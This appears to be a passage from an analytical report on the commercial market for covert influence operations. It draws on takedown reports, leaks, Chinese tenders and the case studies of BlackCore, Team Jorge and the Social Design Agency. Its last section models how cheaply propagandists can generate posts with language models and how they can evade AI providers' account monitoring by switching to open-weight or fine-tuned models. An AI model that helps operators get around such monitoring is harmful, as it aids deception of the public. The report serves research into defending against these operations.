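| Fazze, 2021 | Linked to Russia | Unknown | Fake accounts, attacks on vaccines | Influencers, adverts | $200 | Meta banned it |
| Mind Force, 2022 | Israel | Unknown. Content supported Angola's government | Invented charities and media brands | Adverts | $12,000 | Meta removed the network |
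| LT Media, 2024 | Vietnam | Unknown. Content attacked Qatar | Fake accounts, posts | Adverts | $1.2 million | Meta removed the network |
| BlackCore, 2026 (suspected) | Israel | Unknown | Fake accounts, automated comments, websites | Logos, videos, article placement | Unknown | It deleted its website |

Investigators identified a client for only two of the ten. Even in those cases, a link to a government doesn't show who ordered the fake accounts. CLS Strategies also disputed that its work was foreign interference.

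Takedown reports tend to overstate how much firms do themselves, which makes the in-house column less reliable. Meta groups everything it removes under the network's owner, so if Archimedes had bought its accounts from one shop, its followers from another and its articles from freelancers, its row would probably look the same. Adverts appear in nearly every row because Meta sold them and has records of the sales.

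The August 2026 report contains a few exceptions. A pro-Russian network run from France and Spain used freelancers, and some of its fake profiles seem to have come from account farms. Two Russian operations hired the same contractor, and one of the organisations behind them also placed an article on a "pay-to-play" news site and then advertised it. In a separate case that Meta classifies as fraud, somebody in Pakistan had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant. Meta thinks they were probably stockpiled for later use, since older accounts are worth more.

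Meta concludes that the actors it investigates "increasingly resemble markets rather than campaigns". That description also covers spyware vendors and scammers, and the evidence that it applies to influence operations is narrower. The open trade in ready-made accounts fits the description, but none of these cases shows a client paying for strategy separately. The Israeli network also ran its own clusters of automated accounts to comment on its main ones, a system its operators called "Mother-Child". That looks like vertical integration, although the operators may have bought the accounts in bulk.

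### BlackCore and the French municipal elections

VIGINUM is a French agency that looks for foreign interference in online debate. In March 2026 it detected a campaign against France Unbowed (LFI), a left-wing party, before the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March. It named the operators' methods and infrastructure Rokh Solis and published its technical findings on 11 June.

The campaign had two parts. The first attacked LFI candidates in Marseille, Toulouse and Roubaix. One website posed as the blog of a former employee of the Marseille candidate and accused the candidate of rape. Leaflets pasted around the city carried a code that led to the site. In Toulouse, a Facebook page used the name and logo of a real child-protection charity. It copied the charity's posts for a week, then began posting false accusations against the local candidate.

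In the second part, the operators invented a conflict and ran both sides of it. One website, presented as a guide to help Muslims choose a candidate, listed 108 left-wing politicians, most of them from LFI. The operators welcomed the guide on pages using the name of a dissolved Islamist group and warned against it in the name of an invented Catholic nationalist movement. VIGINUM thinks the aim was to draw attention to both sides and provoke a wider argument about Muslims in France.

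The operators tried to make the material look popular. VIGINUM found 338 comments from 138 accounts on the three main Facebook pages, and nine of the comments under one video appeared in the same minute. Another 39 accounts spread the material through Facebook groups, many of which they had joined the previous September. On X, the supposed former employee had 416 followers on 5 March, nearly all of them accounts created the day before. Three days later the account had 13 followers, probably because X had suspended the rest.

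Few real people seem to have noticed the campaign. The false accusations on the charity page drew no reactions, and VIGINUM saw only five social media posts sharing the voter guide. *Le Monde* exposed part of the campaign on 9 March, and most of the accounts at its centre soon disappeared. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, told Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that neither this campaign nor three others aimed at the elections had spread beyond the operators' own accounts and websites.

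### The evidence against the firm

The first clues pointed to Israel. File names on one website contained Hebrew characters, a TikTok account posing as the Catholic movement was located in Israel, and some of the fake accounts had shared posts from a pro-Israel organisation. VIGINUM then examined BlackCore, which advertised influence services to governments and had registered its web domain in August 2025. Several of the fake accounts on X had changed their names the same month.

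BlackCore claimed in its sales material to have a network of 1,600 fake profiles on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It also described joining online communities and sending private messages in bulk. A server that hosted one of its web pages also hosted several tools for running fake accounts. One tool seems to have used a language model to turn a topic into search terms and then find matching Facebook groups. Another apparently generated details for fake profiles.

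Some of the other links are weaker. A customer on a freelance marketplace commissioned a logo for a fake Palestinian charity connected to the same tools. The customer also ordered a website whose internet addresses matched BlackCore's, but those addresses belong to a popular website builder that uses them for many unrelated customers, so the match proves very little.

VIGINUM has high confidence that the first four websites belong together. It considers an Israeli company "probably" responsible for the campaigns, but says it cannot yet determine with sufficient confidence which company that was or exactly what it did. Dhiver told Pédech only that Rokh Solis "could" share characteristics with BlackCore's activity. Attribution is difficult because BlackCore does not appear in Israel's company register and its tools overlap with those of several registered Israeli technology companies. The evidence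 therefore supports calling BlackCore "suspected", as Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026) does, but not much more.

The same methods or accounts turned up in four other places, with evidence of varying strength:

| Place | What VIGINUM found |
|---|---|
| Angola | 48 fake accounts promoting the government or ruling party, some of which interacted with accounts from the French campaign. A BlackCore web page referred to training for the Angolan government |
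| Scotland | At least 256 accounts that posted about 1,400 comments between January and May 2026, mostly under posts by First Minister John Swinney, the Scottish National Party and the Scottish government. Similar accounts had promoted the fake Palestinian charity |
| New York | Several accounts from the French campaign that joined local groups in October 2025, before the mayoral election. Two shared posts by the candidate Andrew Cuomo |
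| Togo | AI videos that the freelance customer apparently ordered for viewers in Togo or Gabon, and a TikTok account located in Israel that promoted an Israeli hospital in Togo |

The evidence is strongest for Angola because the accounts and BlackCore's own material support the same conclusion. In New York, VIGINUM found accounts in place but very little activity. In Scotland, a party official reported an unusual number of hostile comments from apparent bots, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*.

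The Israeli network that Meta described two months later targeted France's municipal elections, New York's mayoral race, Angola and Togo. It also used AI to write comments in bulk. Meta and VIGINUM may well have found parts of the same operation, but Meta did not name BlackCore, and the overlap could come from two firms sharing clients or methods. The two accounts disagree about Angola, where Meta reported messages against the government and VIGINUM reported messages supporting it.

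Nobody has identified the client in France. VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the investigation could not find the sponsors, "if indeed they exist". Dhiver said the agency works from open sources and cannot trace a possible sponsor that way. L'Orient Today reports that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu asked Israel to explain and to help find whoever was behind the campaign. The Israeli embassy replied that Israel had no intention of interfering in French politics and was waiting for details from France to conduct its own investigation. BlackCore did not answer Reuters' requests for comment.

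If BlackCore was responsible, it did some of the work itself and bought the rest. Its operators ran fake profiles and amplification tools, and they bought logos, videos and the placement of an article on established websites. These purchases fit the reasoning from Coase and Williamson, since a freelancer can produce a logo without knowing anything about Marseille. The software is harder to classify because one of the tools carried another company's name, which could mean that BlackCore bought it from a specialist or that the same people were trading under two names.

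### What happens to a firm after exposure

Of the 22 operations that the dashboard links to marketing firms, six carry a note that Meta banned the firm. A ban covers only Meta's services, so the firm can still sell campaigns on other platforms or try to return with new accounts. New Waves, an Egyptian firm, lost its first network in August 2019 and another in February 2020. Flexell, also Egyptian, was linked to a takedown in October 2019 and to the same February takedown.

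At the prices NATO StratCom COE's researchers paid in 2025, replacing the 1,259 accounts in the Israeli network that Meta took down would cost about €27. The audience is harder to replace. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram profiles, and although some of those followers may have been fake, rebuilding such a following would take time or money. Takedowns should therefore do more damage to a firm that has built up popular pages than to one that sells automated comments.

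Naming a firm matters most if it has a reputation to protect. A communications company with an office in Washington and ordinary corporate clients could lose business that has nothing to do with fake accounts. BlackCore had no registered company and very little public history. It deleted its website and LinkedIn page after the press reports, and its staff could start again under another name. Meta has seen spyware sellers rename themselves after sanctions or lawsuits, though it gives no similar example from the influence trade.

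Sanctions have not always stopped a firm. Meta publicly identified Russia's Social Design Agency in 2022, and Western governments later sanctioned it, but Meta was still removing the firm's new campaigns in 2026. A contractor that depends on the Russian state has little reason to fear losing Western customers.

The public record probably exaggerates how many firms survive. Meta publishes another report when it catches a firm again, but not when a firm closes after a takedown. Researchers have checked which booters (DDoS-for-hire services) came back after being seized, but no one has published a similar follow-up on the influence firms Meta has named.

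### What the reports miss

By the end of 2020, the dashboard had named about 20 companies that sold marketing, media or technical services. Oxford University's inventory, which also drew on press coverage, listed 65. The gap suggests that Meta's reports cover only a minority of even the exposed firms.

That minority is not a random sample, because a network enters it only by using Meta's platforms, attracting an investigator's attention and leaving enough traces to identify its owner. Large networks give investigators more to find, and firms that buy adverts leave payment records, which may be one reason why big spenders feature so heavily. A small agency that pays a few influencers through private messages could escape notice. The reports are therefore good evidence that a firm or method existed, but they do not reliably show how common it is.

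The advertising spend given in takedown reports is also a poor guide to what firms charge. A firm that spent $100 on adverts may have earned a large fee, and one that spent $1 million may have passed most of the client's money to Meta. Without knowing the fee, nobody can calculate the firm's profit or tell whether buying parts of the operation from specialists would have saved money.

Outsiders now have fewer reports to work from. Meta (2026) lists quarterly reports until May 2025 and reports covering longer periods since then. It released its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) on 11 March and the next one in August. These reports still include detailed case studies. Google has usually published short bulletins listing the channels it closed, and TikTok has listed the networks it removed with their size and target, but neither format gives much detail about how a seller organises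 its work.

In August 2026, in its first public disclosure in years, X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not describe the operators, their ties to China, the size of their audience or what the other accounts were doing. The activity of those other accounts matters most for understanding the market. If they were promoting cryptocurrency and shoe shops, the political posts might have been one of thousands of orders placed with a commercial supplier. If they were all pushing Beijing's positions, the farm would look more like a state operation.

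Outside researchers used to answer such questions. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Platforms often supplied the data, until critics began to describe this work as censorship. DiResta has an obvious interest in defending the work, but it could show how much response an operation got. In October 2022, for example, Twitter gave researchers the posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% had received no likes.

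## Leaked files, undercover recordings and interviews with workers

Platforms can see an operation's accounts but seldom its contract, its price or the instructions given to staff. Most of what researchers know about these comes from insiders who talked or whose files leaked. Undercover reporters recorded an Israeli group's sales pitch in 2022, thousands of internal documents leaked from a Moscow contractor in 2024, and files from a Beijing company appeared online in 2025. Chinese government agencies also publish tenders for this kind of work, and a few researchers have interviewed the people who do it.

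### Team Jorge's offer

In July and August 2022, three journalists posing as intermediaries held video calls with a group that called itself Team Jorge. They hinted at a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad to protect his business interests. In December they met the group in Israel. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes their recordings. These were part of Story Killers, an investigation by more than 100 journalists coordinated by the consortium Forbidden Stories. The reporters identified "Jorge" as Tal Hanan, an Israeli who had publicly presented himself as a counter-terrorism expert. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

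Hanan said that the going rate for a presidential campaign was €15 million. For Chad, two months before the vote, the group would accept no less than €6 million. The service included fake accounts, hacking, forged blackmail material and attacks on opponents' phone lines, so these prices are not comparable with an advertising agency's. They are only asking prices, since the journalists never hired the group. Leaked emails show that Hanan had offered his services in Kenya in 2017 to SCL Group, the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which at first turned him down because of the price.

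The group ran its fake accounts with its own software, Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS). Hanan's brother Zohar, whom the group introduced as its chief executive, said that one operator could control about 300 profiles. At the December meeting, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the group also showed a tool that used AI to write false news stories from keywords, a tone and a topic that the operator entered.

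Even so, Team Jorge appears to have bought its SMS verification codes from a public website, for at most 50 cents each. Reporters later connected about 1,700 Twitter accounts to AIMS. Codes for all of them would have cost at most about $850, roughly 1/7,000 of the lowest fee the group quoted for Chad. Coase and Williamson would predict this purchase, since the codes are generic.

Firms at the top of the trade also pass work to each other. Emma Briant, an expert on Cambridge Analytica, told OCCRP that companies in this industry "regularly throw each other work" for deniability and legal cover. Hanan said he lobbied in the United States through consultants who had already registered there, because he had not registered himself. Subcontractors who keep a client's name out of the work can charge more than it would cost in-house, unlike Stigler's specialists, who win business because they are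 cheaper.

### What the reporters could confirm

| Team Jorge's claim | What reporters established |
|---|---|
| It could enter politicians' private accounts | Confirmed. Hanan sent the message "11" from a Kenyan adviser's Telegram account, and the recipient confirmed that it had arrived. A Mozambican minister recognised his own Gmail account |
| It ran campaigns with fake accounts | Confirmed. *Le Monde* and the *Guardian* helped to connect more than 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns |
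| It had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns, 27 of them successful | Evidence of meddling in at least two presidential elections |
| It had attacked computer networks, perhaps during Catalonia's 2014 referendum | Spanish investigators had no evidence of this but thought it plausible |
| It had sold AIMS to the intelligence services of more than ten countries | No confirmation |
| It had six offices and at least 100 staff | No confirmation. Two men who appeared on a call later said that they had never worked with the group |

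The confirmed claims concern the group's access and activity. Nobody confirmed that it had changed the result of an election. Its success rate of 27 out of 33 means little without a list of the campaigns, because a firm that mostly works for favourites would have a high success rate even if its work had no effect.

The Kenyan case is the only one in which outsiders can compare the group's work with a result. The hacked adviser worked for William Ruto, who won the presidency a few weeks later. OCCRP reports that Team Jorge appeared to have become involved in the campaign of Ruto's opponent, Raila Odinga. If the client supported Odinga, the client's candidate lost, but OCCRP could not establish who had hired the group.

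AIMS accounts were also used for commercial work. Some promoted a businessman close to Belarus's president, and others attacked his rival. The businessman's lawyer said his client had never worked with companies that run disinformation campaigns. Accounts that strongly resembled the AIMS ones spread stories accusing a yacht company of servicing sanctioned Russians. The 21 recorded campaigns used about 80 accounts each on average, so one operator with Zohar Hanan's 300 profiles could have run several at once.

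### Inside the Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency is the Moscow firm behind Doppelgänger, the campaign of cloned news sites that Gouliev studied. In September 2024 the US Justice Department published an affidavit containing the campaign's project proposals and notes from its strategy meetings. Three of the proposals concerned the United States, including one for a network of social media influencers. In the same month, journalists in several countries obtained a separate set of files leaked from the firm.

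Euromaidan Press describes three departments. A monitoring team of 24 people followed more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day. Analysts studied the audiences and wrote talking points. A creative department produced articles in the style of local journalists, as well as cartoons, memes, comments and videos. Its output included at least 180 memes a month for Germany and France, and 60 caricatures.

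Judging by these quantities, the creative team was small. According to The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns*, some workers had to produce three or four pictures, videos and memes a day. At that rate, one person would make 63 to 84 items in a month of 21 working days, so three or four people could have supplied all the memes and caricatures. The firm employed several times as many people to read what Western opinion leaders were writing. The same documents told staff to use as little fake news and as much realistic information as possible, which may be one reason the firm needed so many readers.

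SDA bought some of its distribution but apparently kept the planning, monitoring and creative work in-house. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) found that its Doppelgänger campaign relied on Meta's advertising system to reach Europeans, as most of the firms in Meta's takedown reports did.

A newer leak shows how closely the client supervised the firm. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* reports that the leak came from a workplace messaging platform that SDA and Kremlin employees both used. Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* reports that the staff directory also lists the head of Russia's Internet Development Institute. One leaked file sets out projects for 2026 against Europe and Armenia. Khodorkovsky Blog's *Projects 2026*, which translates the file, describes SDA as working under the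 direct supervision of Russia's Presidential Administration and reporting to its first deputy chief of staff.

An official who can message the contractor's staff at any hour has something close to the firm-like arrangement that Coase expected for long-term services. SDA remains a private company, and *The Disinformation Economy* (Diaz Ruiz, Ulver and Pamment, 2025) calls it a "hybrid organization" that applies digital marketing tools to state-sponsored operations. It seems to have wanted more than one customer. Euromaidan Press thinks SDA's promotional video was probably meant for the interior ministry, the emergencies ministry or the Russian parliament.

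### Who exaggerated Doppelgänger's results

The video resembles a film trailer. SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, wearing a camouflage hoodie that reads "Russian Ideological Troops", takes off his sunglasses and sits down at a computer, while SDA promises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" in on-screen text, according to Laine and Morozova (2024). SDA may have needed such a video because it wasn't confident that its client could see its results.

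Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, saw the hacked files, as Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) explain on the website Lawfare. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), he argues that contractors inflate their results to keep their contracts. The officials who pay them have few ways to check the results, and an official who chose the contractor also has a reason to report good news to their superiors.

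In the longest study of the leak, *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) examined more than 3,000 of the firm's documents for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They agree that the campaign's impact was overestimated, but hold Western analysts partly responsible. They also conclude that countermeasures did not have the intended effects and that SDA exploited them to strengthen its position. While Rid focuses mainly on a contractor deceiving its client, they see SDA as one of several participants in a state-backed information war that will go on for a long time.

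The two accounts fit together if the contractor can use its opponents' reports as evidence to show clients. Almost everything a client knows about a covert campaign comes from the firm that ran it. A sanctions notice or an alarmed newspaper article is more convincing than anything the firm could write about itself, because it comes from people with no interest in helping the firm. Researchers who exaggerate an operation's reach may therefore be giving the firm its best evidence.

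They differ more on what would weaken the firm. If its contracts depend on inflated results, sober reporting about how few people saw a campaign could cost it money. If the Kremlin is committed to the effort for strategic reasons, as Pamment and Tsurtsumia's account implies, it may keep funding the effort through many failures. SDA has survived since Meta named it in 2022 and was planning new projects for 2026, which fits both explanations.

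RFE/RL links SDA to a false report about a Dubai apartment belonging to Ukraine's president, which gathered millions of views. Views are not evidence of persuasion, and SDA may not have produced the hoax alone. But an operation that reaches this many people does more than give the firm something to report to its client, so the evidence that Doppelgänger failed does not show that all of SDA's later work failed too.

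### China's public-opinion industry

Chinese officials buy influence services in much larger numbers than anyone in the Russian leak. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, traces the industry to the Communist Party's fear of "public opinion incidents", in which online criticism gets out of control and may end an official's career. In 2016 a central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding to such incidents. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices then began hiring companies to watch for online complaints about them.

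ChinaFile's *Message Control* examined about 3,100 procurement notices and related documents from January 2007 to August 2020. Buyers included propaganda departments, a border inspection station and the organisers of a horticultural exhibition. In Beijing alone, about 40 party and state offices had each sought their own system. For *Outsourcing Surveillance*, Ong, Nie and Lee (2026) drew on a similar number of documents and a dozen interviews with prominent people. They conclude that the state outsources this work because it lacks the technical capacity to do it alone. In *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, Lynette Ong (2026) puts the industry's value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

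Most of the notices are for monitoring, which is not a covert influence operation. Fewer are for commenters or fake accounts. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese State Media Hire Digital Firms to Boost Followers on Facebook, Twitter* found similar tenders aimed at foreign platforms. The table gives examples from both.

| Buyer | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Beijing horticultural exhibition bureau | At least ten internet monitors and commenters |
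| Chengdu Number Two Hospital | At least 50 commenters, with a list of their names |
| Lanzhou traffic police, 2017 | A particular company's software, to bury criticism under automatic replies and upvotes |
| Beijing High People's Court, 2019 | 30,000 accounts on Chinese websites, a capacity of 5,000 posts an hour, and support for 700 commenters at once |
| Tieling police | Thousands of accounts for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, with automated commenting |
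| State media, 2019 | New followers on foreign platforms, with targets based on other state outlets' totals |

The court's order works out at about 43 accounts for each commenter. The legal scholar Rachel Stern told ChinaFile that the scale of the order was unusual. Tieling is a small city, and its officials have little obvious reason to argue on Facebook. Ohlberg says officials make such purchases because they fear that criticism posted abroad, often by Chinese people who live there, could start an incident at home.

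### Standard lists without an open market

Shops made likes a standard product so they could sell the same thing to everyone, but in China the buyers did much of the standardising. In August 2018 the high court in Tibet asked for a system that covered at least 30,000 websites, 3,000 forums and 1,000 digital newspapers, with an accuracy rate above 95%. Six months later, the propaganda unit of an urban management bureau in Beijing asked for exactly the same. ChinaFile suggests that officials were either following central requirements or copying each other's notices. An official who has to satisfy a directive but knows little about software has good reason to copy a specification that someone else has already had approved.

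A company can therefore build one system and sell it to hundreds of offices. Stigler would expect specialist firms where demand is this large and uniform, and Ohlberg found them. Some firms sell monitoring, and others sell apps that assign tasks to commenters, distribute talking points and record who has posted. Many vendors, often local ones, compete to supply agencies with basic monitoring, and none dominates.

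Competition is much weaker for sensitive work. Some agencies award contracts without inviting other bids, often to companies that belong to state media, and the Lanzhou police named the product they wanted in their notice. Several notices used identical wording to demand bidders with "a high degree of political sensitivity". Others required bidders to have facilities abroad, because the supplier was not allowed to bypass China's internet controls to read foreign sites. Each of these conditions excludes bidders who could have done the technical work. Military and intelligence agencies usually publish no details.

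A tender can thus list standard items in exact quantities even though only a few firms have a realistic chance of winning. The buyer knows what it has ordered, but a procurement procedure determines the price, and an unknown buyer who can pay cannot simply place the same order.

Suppliers can also be hard to trace. ChinaTalk's *Selling China's Story* traced two of a tourism bureau's contracts for overseas social media work to a company in Shenzhen. Under its registered name, the company had no website, no social media accounts and no regular job postings in Chinese, and most of its resources seemed to be in the United States. Its work may have been ordinary tourism promotion. Still, an investigator who started from the company's posts abroad would have had trouble finding the contracts.

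Many contracts specify a number of reports or followers. Beijing's propaganda office ordered at least 274 reports on foreign media coverage from a subsidiary of the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, according to the China Media Project. Auditors can easily check these numbers, but they give the supplier no reason to find out whether anyone abroad thinks better of Beijing.

### The GoLaxy documents

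In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to a collection of PDFs in Chinese. The 399 pages appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with nearly 1,000 employees, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Vanderbilt has since put them online, and in *The GoLaxy Documents* Goldstein and Benson invite others to examine them.

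Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses AI personas to send people tailored messages (*The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). According to the documents, GoLaxy searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts for opponents of the 2020 national security law, then used fake profiles to "correct" them. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it suggested ways to undermine the governing party. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. Goldstein and Benson conclude that AI propaganda like this is already in use.

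GoLaxy denied developing a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. When the *New York Times* asked the company for comment, Goldstein watched pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships.

The profiles are easier to believe than the personas, because collecting public data on politicians is routine for a monitoring company and the documents contain no examples of the tailored conversations. Ohlberg, who reads the same files more cautiously, notes that researchers who examined GoLaxy's fake accounts found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. Making each account behave like a person also took more effort than producing accounts in bulk. Fully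 automatic systems were still mostly in testing, and human operators did much of the work across the industry.

These admissions deserve more weight than the company's claims about its power, because a firm gains nothing by pretending to be short of money. They also suggest that AI would first help the company write well in foreign languages. Ohlberg points out that Chinese firms have lacked staff who can do this.

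GoLaxy's files list partner companies, including Zhongke Ruijian for creating virtual personas. This looks like an exception to Williamson's reasoning, which suggested that firms would build personas in-house. However, it is weak evidence of an open market in personas, because both companies are offshoots of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research institution. Companies with the same parent can share valuable assets with less fear of exploitation than unrelated companies could. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the academy regularly develops a technology and spins off a company, which then sells it to state bodies.

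### How workers get their tasks and pay

Researchers can interview workers who appear in leaked files only as names on a payroll. In the Philippine hierarchy that Ong and Cabañes described, workers at the bottom who ran fake accounts could explain their tasks in detail, even if they had never met the client.

*Inside the Shadowy World of Disinformation for Hire in Kenya*, a 2021 Mozilla Foundation report by Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo, describes a looser arrangement. It combines Twitter data with interviews of influencers who had taken part in political campaigns. Anonymous organisers sent hashtags, content and instructions through WhatsApp groups, and the influencers posted together to push a topic into Twitter's list of trends. The influencers earned roughly $10 to $15 a day for taking part in three campaigns.

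An organiser in this system needs no office and hardly any supervision, because the list of trending topics shows whether the job is done. The Kenyan influencers were also more interchangeable than the Philippine ones. Anyone with a reasonable number of followers could copy a hashtag from a WhatsApp group, whereas the Philippine strategists put together their own teams.

Later research treats this as a branch of ordinary online work. *Disinformation-for-Hire as Everyday Digital Labor*, Rafael Grohmann and Jonathan Corpus Ong's introduction to a 2024 collection of studies, places it alongside other insecure jobs on digital platforms. The Chinese tenders support this view. China's tax administration wanted ten people to work in three shifts around the clock, while the border station in Shenzhen wanted five people from 8:00 to 5:30. Since 2013 a centre under the labour ministry has trained "Internet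 Public Opinion Analysts", and two of the tenders ask for its certificate.

Managers in this trade have to deal with workers who do the minimum. The Beijing High People's Court wanted software that would score each comment its staff posted. Copied text and comments of three characters or fewer would score zero, later comments would score lower, and a comment that mentioned internet commenting would lose six points. Rewarding originality made sense in 2019 because writing a new comment took some effort. A commenter with a language model can now produce an original comment in seconds, so the same score would be a much weaker measure of who had been working.

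### Weighing boasts, tenders and testimony

The reliability of a leaked document depends on why it was written. SDA's trailer and Team Jorge's list of victories were made to impress buyers. Project proposals describe what a firm hoped to sell, and many are never carried out. Meeting notes, staff lists and complaints about money are better evidence because people wrote them for practical purposes. People who leak files also choose what to release, and rarely explain how they chose.

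Undercover reporters posing as buyers can ask for a demonstration. Hanan forgot to delete a message for its recipient, and that message showed that he controlled the Telegram account. Without it, the reporters would have had only another recorded boast. But they met a sales team, so they learned much about what the group offered and little about how it divided the work or what previous clients had actually paid.

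Tenders give a buyer's requirements in detail, but a court that orders 30,000 accounts may receive fewer or never use them. Interviews are the best source on pay and subcontracting, although the people who agree to talk may play down their own part and seldom identify the client. The trade seems to consist of many small teams in Kenya and the Philippines, while the Russian and Chinese files show companies with departments. Some of that difference probably comes from relying on interviews in one case and leaked files in the other, since an influencer knows only their own WhatsApp group, while a company's server holds the staff list.

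### Full-service firms on the five market tests

| Test | Team Jorge | Social Design Agency | Commenting services in Chinese tenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately traded stage | Partly. It claimed to sell its software alone, but pitched whole campaigns | Little sign of it. Monitoring, planning and content came from one firm | Yes. Agencies order accounts, software and commenters as separate items |
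| Standard product | No. The offer for Chad covered one election and one deadline | No. It wrote proposals for each country | Largely, because buyers copy specifications |
| Posted price | No. Hanan quoted a rate and then a lower minimum | No. The firm negotiated with officials | No. Procurement sets the price |
| Interchangeable sellers | Hardly. Few firms combine hacking with fake accounts | Hardly, while its staff work so closely with the Kremlin | Often for basic services, seldom for sensitive ones |
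| Quality the buyer can check | Access yes, effect on the vote no | Output yes, effect on opinion no | Quantity yes, effect on opinion no |

The Chinese column scores best, but only for individual parts of a campaign. A propaganda office that buys accounts, software and ten commenters still has to decide what they should argue, so it is in effect doing the job of a full-service firm.

Covert persuasion is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't readily judge its quality even after they have bought it, so each of these sellers showed them something else. Hanan made the cleverest choice, a live view of a minister's inbox. The access was real and impressive, and it left buyers inclined to believe his next claim, about 27 successful elections, though breaking into an inbox has little to do with swaying a vote. SDA could show its output, and a Chinese vendor can show that its system publishes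 5,000 posts an hour.

Buyers may have sensible reasons to accept this. An official who must prove that the department responded to an incident needs a record of activity, and the 5,000 posts an hour provide one. A presidential candidate may think €6 million is worth spending if there is even a small chance that the operation works and the opponent might hire the firm instead. Sellers can survive on such customers without ever changing a vote, and a more effective rival would struggle to take their business because it could not prove that it was better.

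## Models of what generative AI does to costs

Generative AI gives influence-operation firms an obvious way to spend less on writing. Lower costs benefit a firm even if it can't prove its campaigns work. Musser (2023) built the first formal model of how much propagandists could save this way in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*.

### The first formal model

The model compares the cost of having a worker write a short social media post with the cost of having a language model draft it and a worker approve or reject the draft.

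| Symbol | Meaning | Range assumed |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| *L* | Posts a worker writes per hour | 5 to 25 |
| *α* | How many times faster a worker can generate and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| *IC* | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | Left open |
| *λ* | Chance that the AI company detects the operator, per draft | Left open |
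| *P* | Cost to the operator of each detection | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |

The wages and writing speeds come from press reports about Russian troll factories. Musser took the values of *α* from studies of programmers using AI coding tools, so they are a rough guess for propaganda.

A handwritten post costs *w*/*L*, which averages 44 cents across these ranges. AI is cheaper when

(*w*/*αL* + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

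The bracket contains the cost of reviewing one draft and the cost of generating it. Dividing by *p* accounts for rejected drafts, because a worker reviews 1/*p* drafts on average to find a usable one. Generation costs so little compared with labour that the condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. If only one draft in four is usable, the worker has to review drafts more than four times as fast as they write posts.

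Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges. On average, AI started to save money once 25% of drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, or roughly 70% of the cost of writing them. That estimate ranges widely, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mainly because propagandists' wages and working speed are poorly known.

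Few clients need ten million posts. Only three countries had posted more than that in the incomplete data that Twitter released for 2018 to 2021. Commercial campaigns can be much smaller. VIGINUM found 338 Facebook comments in the campaign against France Unbowed, and AI would have saved about $100 on them at the model's average values.

### Monitored services and open-weight models

Companies that sell access to their models can watch for propagandists and ban them. Musser assumes that a banned operator can always open another account, at an average cost of $6.84 in a worker's time. If 75% of drafts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the company would have to catch the operator about once every 25 drafts to make AI not worth using, and a detection rate below one in a thousand would make little difference.

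Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight, make monitoring much less effective. An operator who finds the bans too expensive can switch to one, so monitoring can never cost the operator more than the switch would. For *n* posts, that maximum is

*n* × (*w*/*αL* + *IC*) × (1/*p*₂ − 1/*p*₁)

where *p*₁ is the usable share for the monitored model and *p*₂ for the open-weight one. If the open-weight model is 90% as reliable and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, the maximum is under $250,000 for ten million posts, or less than 2.5 cents each. Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for models with usable shares of 75% and 70%. That looks like a mistake, because the formula gives about $96,000 at the average values.

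Operators could also pay to improve a model. Spending $600 to adapt an open-weight model pays off after about 130,000 posts if the alternative is an equally good service that detects one draft in a thousand. Training a new model for $4.6 million pays off only after about 410 million posts, so even most governments would do better to adapt an existing one.

### A worked example

The same reasoning is easier to follow with *R*, the number of drafts a worker reviews per hour, and *g*, the cost of generating each one:

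cost of a handwritten post = *w*/*L*

cost of an AI post = (*g* + *w*/*R*) / *p*

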